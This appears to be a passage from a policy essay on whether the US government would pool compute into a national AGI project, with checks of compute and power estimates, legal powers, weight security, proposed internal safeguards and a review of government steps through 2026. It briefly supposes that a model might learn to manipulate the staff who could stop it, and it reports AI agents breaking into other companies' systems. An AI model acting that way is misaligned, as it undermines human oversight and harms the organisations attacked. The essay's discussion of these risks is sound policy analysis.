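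New construction would be the hardest thing to hide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that satellite images can provide independent evidence of it. At Horinger's efficiency, a million H100-equivalents would need about 2.1 gigawatts for the chips alone, and the site would also need cooling equipment and substations on that scale. China is building so many large data centres that one more would attract little attention, but most of them have known owners and customers. A two-gigawatt site with no known owner or customers would be difficult to explain as ordinary business.

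## What a government project could add

American companies already own most of the world's AI chips and are buying new ones about as fast as factories can make them. The case for a government project therefore depends on what it would add to private development and what it would damage.

### Checking the 2e29 estimate

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a national project could complete a training run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027. Their first method starts from money. They assume that the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, which matches Apollo's peak share of GDP, and that an H100 provides 2.2e10 FLOP per second for each dollar:

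0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2e10 × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2e29 FLOP

The 0.8 is the share of the budget spent on hardware. The bracket adds up the computing bought over the three years, with each dollar buying 1.3 times as much as the year before. The run lasts 100 days at 40% utilisation, and the final factor of 2 comes from switching to 8-bit arithmetic. The result is about 5,700 times GPT-4's training compute, a little over half the headline figure of 10,000.

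Their second method counts chips by projecting Nvidia's sales to American customers, and arrives at 27 million H100-equivalents. They say these could perform about 3e29 FLOP in 100 days. That figure seems to omit something, because the first method's utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic would give 1.9e29. The headline estimate of 2e29 FLOP is therefore at the top of what the two methods support. The date is also optimistic, because a 100-day run ending in December 2027 has to start in mid-September, but three full years of spending from July 2025 would last until mid-2028.

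The power estimate has a bigger problem. Berg and Ho say that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, or about 0.27 kilowatts each. They start from a server that draws 10,200 watts for eight H100s, add 10% for overheads and allow for newer chips being more efficient. They then multiply by 0.4 because the run achieves 40% utilisation. Without that last step, the estimate would be 18.5 gigawatts.

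The step is hard to justify because a chip waiting for data lowers utilisation but still uses a good deal of power. Some discount is fair, since servers rarely draw their maximum. If they drew 80% of that, the project would need about 15 gigawatts. But the power supply has to cover the peaks.

Data from existing sites also support the higher estimate. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for what Epoch AI estimates at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Colossus 2, which has newer chips, needs about 0.86 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The 18.5-gigawatt estimate implies 0.69 kilowatts, which is plausible for a stock that includes many chips from 2027, but the 0.27 kilowatts implied by the lower estimate is not.

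This undermines Berg and Ho's claim that power would be easy to find for a single site, which they chose as the hardest case. They pointed to 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants due in 2027, which would cover their estimate of 7.4 gigawatts but less than half of the corrected 18.5. They also suggested expanding a site already under construction by diverting electricity from nearby plants. At Abilene in Texas, this would take 2–3% of the state's generating capacity on their figures and about 10% on the corrected one. At Homer City in Pennsylvania, the share would rise from 6% to 29%. A project would almost certainly have to link many sites, as some developers already do.

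### The same calculation in late 2026

The government didn't start such a project in 2025, but companies kept buying chips. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of that year. If the total grows 2.6-fold in 2026, the latest annual rate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, it will reach 52 million. The American share of 72% would be about 37 million. If installation takes three months, perhaps 30 million of those would be running.

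So without a project, the United States will probably have more than 27 million working H100-equivalents a year earlier than Berg and Ho expected. The comparison slightly overstates the companies' progress, because Berg and Ho counted only Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of the total at just over 60%, so about 22 million of the American chips would be Nvidia's.

What a project could do with them depends on how many it pooled. The estimates below assume a 100-day run with the same utilisation and arithmetic as before.

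| Chips used at the end of 2026 | H100-equivalents | Size of run |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, the largest site | 1.5 million | 1e28 FLOP |
| Everything OpenAI uses | 7 million | 5e28 FLOP |
| Nvidia chips used by the five leading developers | 12 million | 8e28 FLOP |
| Everything the five leading developers use | 20 million | 1.4e29 FLOP |
| Every working AI chip in the United States | 30 million | 2e29 FLOP |

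The five developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories of Google and Meta. Their totals start from Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. They assume that OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute in 2026, which Epoch AI thought likely in May, and that the other three grow only as fast as the world's stock of compute. A different guess about any one developer could easily move the total by several million.

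Pooling all five would give a project about 2.9 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. Berg and Ho expected pooling to multiply the largest project's compute by four or five. The factor was 3.5 at the end of 2025, and it shrinks as the biggest developers take a larger share of the world's chips.

The gain for a single training run is smaller still. Google uses its own chips, and Anthropic uses a mixture of Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's. These chips need different software and can't easily work on the same run. Using only the Nvidia chips, the project would have about 1.7 times OpenAI's compute. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI would reach that amount by itself in seven months. The other chips would still be useful for experiments, generating training data and running finished models.

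A project could gain more by changing how the chips are used. OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers in 2025, and its final training runs take only a small share of the rest. A government could give half the pool to one training run and accept slow or expensive chatbots. A company could do the same with its own chips, but it would lose its customers to rivals.

Berg and Ho name two other limits. Developers normally work up to a very large run through a series of smaller ones, to find faults that appear only at scale. Even so, GPT-4.5 took more time and work than expected. Going from the largest known run, 5e26 FLOP, to 1.4e29 in three roughly equal steps would mean increasing compute more than sixfold each time. At 100 days a run, this would take ten months, not counting time to study the results, and extra chips would do little to shorten it.

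The other limit is war, because a crisis over Taiwan could cut off the supply of new chips. Such a crisis is also one of the most likely reasons for the US government to start a project. If the supply were cut off, pooling would be more valuable, because the country would have to rely on the chips it already had.

### Pooling, priority and permits

Companies are now paying for computing power themselves, whereas past government programmes mattered partly because nobody else would have paid for them. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP and on Apollo at 0.8%. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) put American investment in AI data centres and their equipment at about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. If that investment has grown as fast as the capital spending of the four largest technology companies, it passed 1%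 by the third quarter. With ordinary computing included, the first-quarter share was 1.4–1.5%.

The AI figure is approximate, because Epoch AI counts spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend as AI spending. Private investment also differs from a programme budget, because competing companies split it and much of it goes to serving customers. But a project that received Apollo's share of GDP would no longer outspend the private sector.

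Another $244 billion a year would not quickly buy twice as many chips. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that chip production has become a binding constraint and that new factories take years to build. In the short run, a government that simply outbid companies would mostly raise chip prices. Public money would matter more if private finance ran short, which is possible now that the largest spenders are using up their cash.

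A national project would help with compute mainly by pooling existing chips, getting priority for new ones, and getting permits faster. The government has few chips of its own. Pilz and colleagues found that industry's share of AI supercomputing performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. But private ownership is concentrated, which makes pooling easier to organise. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

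Only pooling requires a single project. The government can give several companies priority for turbines or permission to build on federal land, and the Trump administration already promises faster permits in its plan for private development.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The most obvious legal tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Its powers would affect an AI project in several ways:

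- Priority. This is the power behind the DX rating that the congressional commission proposed. Nvidia, for example, would have to supply the project before Microsoft. It would still get paid, and the law protects it from claims by customers whose orders it delays.
- Allocation. The president can direct the distribution of materials, services and facilities for national defence. To control the general civilian market for a material, he must first find that it is scarce and essential, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption.
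- Expansion. The government can offer loans, guarantees and purchase commitments to companies that build new capacity, such as turbine or memory factories.
- Coordination. Competitors can make certain agreements at the government's request with some protection from antitrust law.

Presidents use the act often. Berg and Ho count more than a hundred uses during the Covid pandemic. They compare its priorities to the AAA rating that put the Manhattan Project ahead of other wartime buyers.

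Their further claim that a president could use the act to requisition power plants is doubtful, because Congress let the act's explicit power to requisition property lapse in 1953. To take over a plant's output or a cloud company's existing chips, a president would have to rely on the act's allocation power, whose scope is contested. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

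Washington can't compel foreign suppliers either. It could order Nvidia to deliver its chips to the project first, but it couldn't order TSMC to make more of them in Taiwan, or South Korean companies to make more memory. Any chips the project gained this way would be taken from American companies.

Pooling 20 million H100-equivalents for 100 days would cost about $100 billion, based on OpenAI's compute spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, when it was using an average of roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents, so each cost about $18,000 a year. A national project could afford $100 billion, but that figure doesn't include compensating the companies for lost business.

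### Protecting the weights

Security could justify a project even if it added no compute. A 2024 report by RAND describes five levels of protection for model weights, according to the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers | Rough budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an opportunity | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
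| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

If AGI is as important as supporters of a race believe, China would treat stealing it as a top priority, so the weights would need level 5 security. Developers publish too little for outsiders to tell exactly which level each has reached. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and most insiders but not the most sophisticated state attackers, which is roughly level 3. There is no public evidence that any developer has reached level 5. Hastings-Woodhouse reports RAND's finding that developers may be unable to keep weights from determined states without government help.

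Companies can disconnect a data centre from the internet and limit who can enter it. Only a state can check employees against intelligence files, warn of an operation its spies have discovered, arrest foreign agents or threaten retaliation. It could do all this for private companies, as it does for defence contractors.

A project's more distinctive advantage is that it wouldn't have to sell anything. OpenAI serves about a billion people, so copies of its models have to run in many data centres, most of which belong to other companies. A project could keep its best model at one or two isolated sites and give access to a few hundred people.

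A government project couldn't have both the largest possible training run and the best possible security, at least until it could build secure sites of its own. Training on 20 million H100-equivalents would take at least 13 sites even if each were as large as Colossus 2, and in practice many more. Each site that held the weights would need level 5 protection, but companies designed most of these buildings for commercial customers.

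### Safeguards inside a project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* takes no position on whether a government project should exist. Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make one less dangerous, and proposes, among other things:

- An emergency stop. Anyone on the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power with a cord that stops the production line.
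- Checkpoints. The technical team would have to present evidence of safety before starting to train a model, after pretraining, before using it internally, and before giving it new permissions. Going ahead would take a supermajority of the project's board.
- A board that can refuse. Congress would give binding authority to civilian experts, chosen much like the members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints up to five of those, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. But the Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations.
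- Independent risk estimates. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people managing a risk weren't also the ones measuring it.
- A limit on automated research. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it, so the project would cap the speedup.

She also wants an office to collect intelligence on rivals' progress, separate from the teams building AGI, who might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. The office would monitor chip smuggling and the electricity use of Chinese data centres, for example. It would also plan for crises such as the theft of the model weights, a threat of war, or an attempted coup by people inside the project.

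This is one of her best proposals, and the government could adopt it without a project. Sound intelligence about China would be most useful before Washington decides whether to start one. She also proposes a national laboratory programme to develop ways of verifying an international agreement, including chips that block forbidden computations. A prototype might take about 18 months. She would place the programme outside the main project, with looser secrecy so that foreign researchers could take part, and it could start now.

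Race pressure would probably determine which of the other safeguards the project kept. An emergency channel or an independent risk team would take little time, but checkpoints could take much more. If each of the four reviews took a month, one model would be delayed by four months, about as far as the best Chinese model was behind the Americans in July 2026. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that researchers can't yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would have to expect long pauses. She also warns that inconclusive tests might tempt the project's leaders to accept some risk of catastrophe rather than be overtaken.

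A government project could at least apply the same rules to the whole national effort. But Congress would have to make the board's authority binding before the race became close. Once the president believed China was about to win, a board he had largely appointed would find it hard to refuse him, and if it did refuse, he could ask Congress to change the law. A licensing law could give a similar board power over private companies, but it would have the same weakness.

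### Disruption, staff and rivals' reactions

Starting a project would disrupt the developers' work, which would offset some or all of these gains. Pooling the five developers' compute would give the project a lead over OpenAI equivalent to about 14 months of growth at 2.5-fold a year, or eight months at fivefold. A merger that stopped useful work for that long would erase the whole gain. The project would have to combine companies that use different chips, software and training methods, and decide whose approach to continue. It could reduce the disruption by leaving the teams where they are and taking only part of their compute, but it would gain less.

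The greatest financial danger is that a project could stop the private investment it depends on. Companies buy chips because they expect to earn money from them. If the government took the chips whenever it needed them, or used them for training while customers waited, investors would have less reason to pay for the next generation. Total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, about four times the annual budget in Berg and Ho's estimate. A project could therefore begin with more compute than any company but, three years later, have less than the companies would have had without it. Guaranteed rental payments would lower this risk but make the project more expensive.

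A government project would probably also lose some researchers. Some would refuse to do secret or military work, or to move to a closed site. Others, including many Chinese nationals, would fail a security check and might take their knowledge abroad. A contractor arrangement would at least let the project pay private-sector salaries, which matters when companies such as Meta offer top researchers enormous pay packages.

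Rivals would respond too. The most serious possibility is sabotage or an attack, and Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project should prepare even for nuclear threats. China could also copy the project. It had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for a 100-day run of about 1.4e28 FLOP if it could use them all together. That is a tenth of what the pooled American developers could do, but 28 times the largest known run. Because China's chips are scattered among many owners and often idle, pooling them might help China proportionally more than it would help the United States. An American project might therefore lead China to pool its chips, the step that would most improve its position.

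## What governments have done so far

Aschenbrenner predicted that a US government AGI project would be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. At the end of November 2026 there was no public sign of one. President Trump had backed a private building plan, started an AI programme for scientists, signed a voluntary safety agreement with six companies and put four officials in charge of coordinating policy. None of these steps pools developers' chips or pays the developers to build AGI together. The prediction still has two years to come true.

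### Stargate and the orders of July 2025

The day after his inauguration in January 2025, Trump joined the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. The three companies and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, were to provide the initial funding. Trump promised to help with electricity and permits. The government invested nothing and gained no say over what OpenAI trains.

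Stargate's backers proposed to spend an average of $125 billion a year, almost exactly what Berg and Ho give as today's equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak. But the money was meant for a single company, whose rivals were making large plans of their own.

Trump signed two further orders on 23 July 2025. The first speeds up federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and lets the Commerce Department support these projects with loans, grants or tax incentives. The second directs the department to choose groups of companies to sell complete packages of American chips, models and applications abroad, with government-backed finance. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* lists both among three orders "reshaping the country".

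Both orders bind federal agencies but not companies, which can accept or ignore the offers. The export order works slightly against a national project, because chip production is limited and a project would need those chips at home.

### The Genesis Mission

The third order on the website started the Genesis Mission, which comes closest to a Manhattan Project in its language. In the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), Trump calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" to speed up science. The order doesn't mention AGI.

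The Energy Department has to connect its supercomputers, cloud services and scientific data into one platform. Researchers will use it to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments in automated laboratories. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. It also gave the department 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them. In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects.

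Companies take part by agreement. The department must write rules on who owns the resulting inventions and how to protect trade secrets, which would hardly be necessary if the government were taking the companies over. The order provides no money of its own, and it says seven times that some part of the work depends on funds Congress has appropriated. Critics complain that the programme has been funded partly by cuts to other research.

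The Energy Department's annual budget is around $50 billion, less than half the Manhattan Project's peak in today's terms, and most of it goes to other things. The programme's computers are also small by commercial standards. The largest one announced, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is planned to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. That would make it about a sixth the size of Colossus 2.

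### Planning for AGI

The only step Congress has taken on AGI by name is to create a committee. In July 2025, the U.S. Senate bill *119 S2604 IS* (2025) proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Defense Department. The idea became law that December as part of the annual defence act, with the committee renamed the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and most of the other members are senior officers and officials. Under the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), they have to:

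- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing it
- plan how the armed forces would adopt such systems while letting people override them
- estimate the money, staff and infrastructure this would take.

The law doesn't define AGI, as Lawfare points out, so the committee can choose a definition that makes its job easy or hard. The committee has no power over companies and no budget for building anything. It expires at the end of 2027, in the middle of the period when Aschenbrenner expects a project to start.

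A June 2026 White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has more practical effect. Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

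Companies can also decline, and the order states that it authorises no compulsory licence or approval for new models. On The Cairo Review's path towards nationalisation, the order provides visibility on a voluntary basis but takes no step towards conditional permission. The testing could still matter later, because officials who have tested every leading model in secret would know much better which company to approach, and when.

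### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia each promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems.

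The agreement has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but didn't sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government appoints no auditor and the companies have no agreed method of testing, so each can pick an auditor and a test that suit it.

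IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the line most relevant to a national project: "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signatories assume that there will be several developers. They also say that it may eventually make sense to turn the four controls into law, which would mean regulating private companies, as Aschenbrenner's opponents prefer.

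Official language has become a poor guide to what the government is aiming for. On the day of the Accord, Trump also ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their writing, and gave them 60 days to propose a definition. The "race for Super Intelligence" on the White House website may therefore just mean a race in AI. The website's argument that whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards is the Action Plan's, with one word changed. Trump went further at the signing, saying "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. That sounds like a belief in decisive advantage, but he didn't explain what the winner would be able to do.

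Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a committee of four officials. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* introduces them: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the committee, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering office, and the government's personnel office. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government's role should be. They will also review how agencies learn about hacks and other AI incidents and how agencies could respond under existing law.

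Trump's announcement, which Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes in full, mentions no budget, chips or staff. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that the Force is not a research laboratory. But Clayton shares one of Aschenbrenner's main beliefs. He told the Wall Street Journal that being first would put the United States in a better position to deal with the risks.

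In the first visible follow-up, the Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will coordinate investigations and prosecutions that involve AI, act as the department's contact with Clayton's group, and pursue foreign states and criminals who misuse American AI. Better law enforcement would help AI companies protect their models while remaining separate companies.

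### Scoring the steps

Berg and Ho's three features of an "AI Manhattan Project" give a simple test:

| Step | Started by the US government | Pools private compute | Spends 0.4–0.8% of GDP a year on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, January 2025 | No | No | Planned, with private money |
| Permit and export orders, July 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Yes | No, companies join by agreement | No |
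| Steering committee, December 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| Model-testing order, June 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Accord, September 2026 | Yes, with six companies | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Yes | No | No |

No step so far has more than one of the features of a national project. The government has started some inexpensive steps, and companies have paid for the expensive one. Nobody has pooled resources, though pooling would add the most to a government project's compute.

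The attack on Hugging Face in July was arguably the kind of alarming demonstration Aschenbrenner had in mind, and the main responses were a voluntary agreement and a request for a report. This counts a little against his prediction that Washington would move "slowly at first, then all at once", though a worse incident might produce a different response. He could reply that the Manhattan Project also started slowly, but that makes inaction look like confirmation of his prediction.

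*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a study of forecasters' and experts' views, warns that AI may develop quickly and pass an important threshold without an event dramatic enough to make officials act in time, in which case the government might never catch up.

### Why people call it a Manhattan Project

The Energy Department's national laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, and Trump's order mentions this origin in the same sentence that compares the Genesis Mission to the project. The administration's comparisons vary. The order claims similarity only in urgency and ambition, while members of the administration compared the mission with the Manhattan Project and Apollo in scale (McKenzie, 2025). The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), published the same day as the order, names only Apollo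 as the inspiration.

Others use the label "Manhattan Project" for whatever large effort they favour. SCSP's *AI-for-Science* applies it to a national research platform. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* applies it to a plan in which soldiers would help build and guard data centres. The paper also argues that AI needs a large network of companies more than "secluded cloisters of scientists", which is close to the opposite of Los Alamos.

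Even the congressional commission that popularized the phrase "Manhattan Project" for AGI in 2024 hardly developed the idea. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* reports that neither "Manhattan Project" nor "AGI" appears in the commission's 800-page report outside the recommendation itself, and suggests that somebody may have inserted the recommendation late. The phrase is useful to officials because it conveys that something is urgent and deserves money without committing anyone to secrecy, a merger or a particular budget. Their use of it is therefore almost no evidence of what they are doing.

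### Talks with China

The Trump administration says it is in an AI race, but it has also begun talking to China. At a summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on AI and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

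Whether that meeting took place depends on what counts as a meeting. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun, but described the incident channel as something the two countries were still setting up. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by the end of the month.

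Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese news agency Xinhua was vaguer, reporting that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding.

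In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed in public statements that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more military decisions but is much less firm. Neither side has explained how the other could check compliance or what being "involved" means, and the term technically covers an officer who has five seconds to approve a machine's recommendation.

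None of this limits how much compute either country can use. Exchanging test methods is similar to sharing safety research, which Rendall and colleagues recommend. The incident channel could also keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If hundreds of American AI agents broke into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing would want to hear quickly that nobody had ordered it. The two countries are still competing, though. Bessent also told CNBC that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

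### Europe and the Gulf

Other governments' programmes hardly change who could win a race to AGI. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund to help build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Five of them filled with Blackwell chips would have 1.25 million H100-equivalents in total, less than Colossus 2 has now, and many researchers and companies would share them. The United Arab Emirates plans a larger 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which could hold nearly six million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing. But the campus depends on American chips, which need American export licences, and its intended users include OpenAI and other American companies. For now it looks more like an extension of American capacity than a third competitor, although the Emirati government would control the land.

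### Signs of a real change

Two reports due early in 2027 should show which approach officials favour. The steering committee's report is due on 31 January, and the law requires a public version. The Super Intelligence Force's report is due about a day later, if its 120-day deadline runs from Trump's announcement. A recommendation to write the Accord into law would suggest that officials favour regulated competition, while a request for money to buy or build large amounts of compute would suggest that they favour a national project.

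Congress would have to grant that money, and the political mood there doesn't favour a race. Democrats won majorities in the November elections and, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), are likely to investigate the technology companies' dealings with the administration. Later that month, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The year's discussion of public ownership, including Senator Sanders's proposal, has mostly been about who should profit from AI, and a government could own half of every developer while leaving them as separate companies.

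A project on Berg and Ho's scale would be hard to fund in secret, because even at the lower end it would cost about as much as all US intelligence agencies combined. But the first stage could be much cheaper and easier to hide. It might also look like ordinary procurement, since *The US Government's Role* found that consortia and private contracts were the most common forms of government-led projects. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Contracts of that size buy access to models and some custom work. A contract worth tens of billions, with several developers as joint contractors, would go well beyond that.

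Staffing changes might be an earlier sign of a national project. It would be significant if leading researchers from several companies applied for security clearances at once, stopped publishing and moved to the same site, or if developers began taking foreign nationals off their most important projects. A few more clearances would mean little, because companies already employ cleared staff to serve government customers.

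Pooled chips would be the clearest sign of a national project, and the government could hardly conceal them. If an order under the Defense Production Act or a very large contract gave one programme the use of several developers' clusters, those developers would have to cut off customers or ration access to their models. Millions of people would notice the disruption within days, even if they weren't told the reason.
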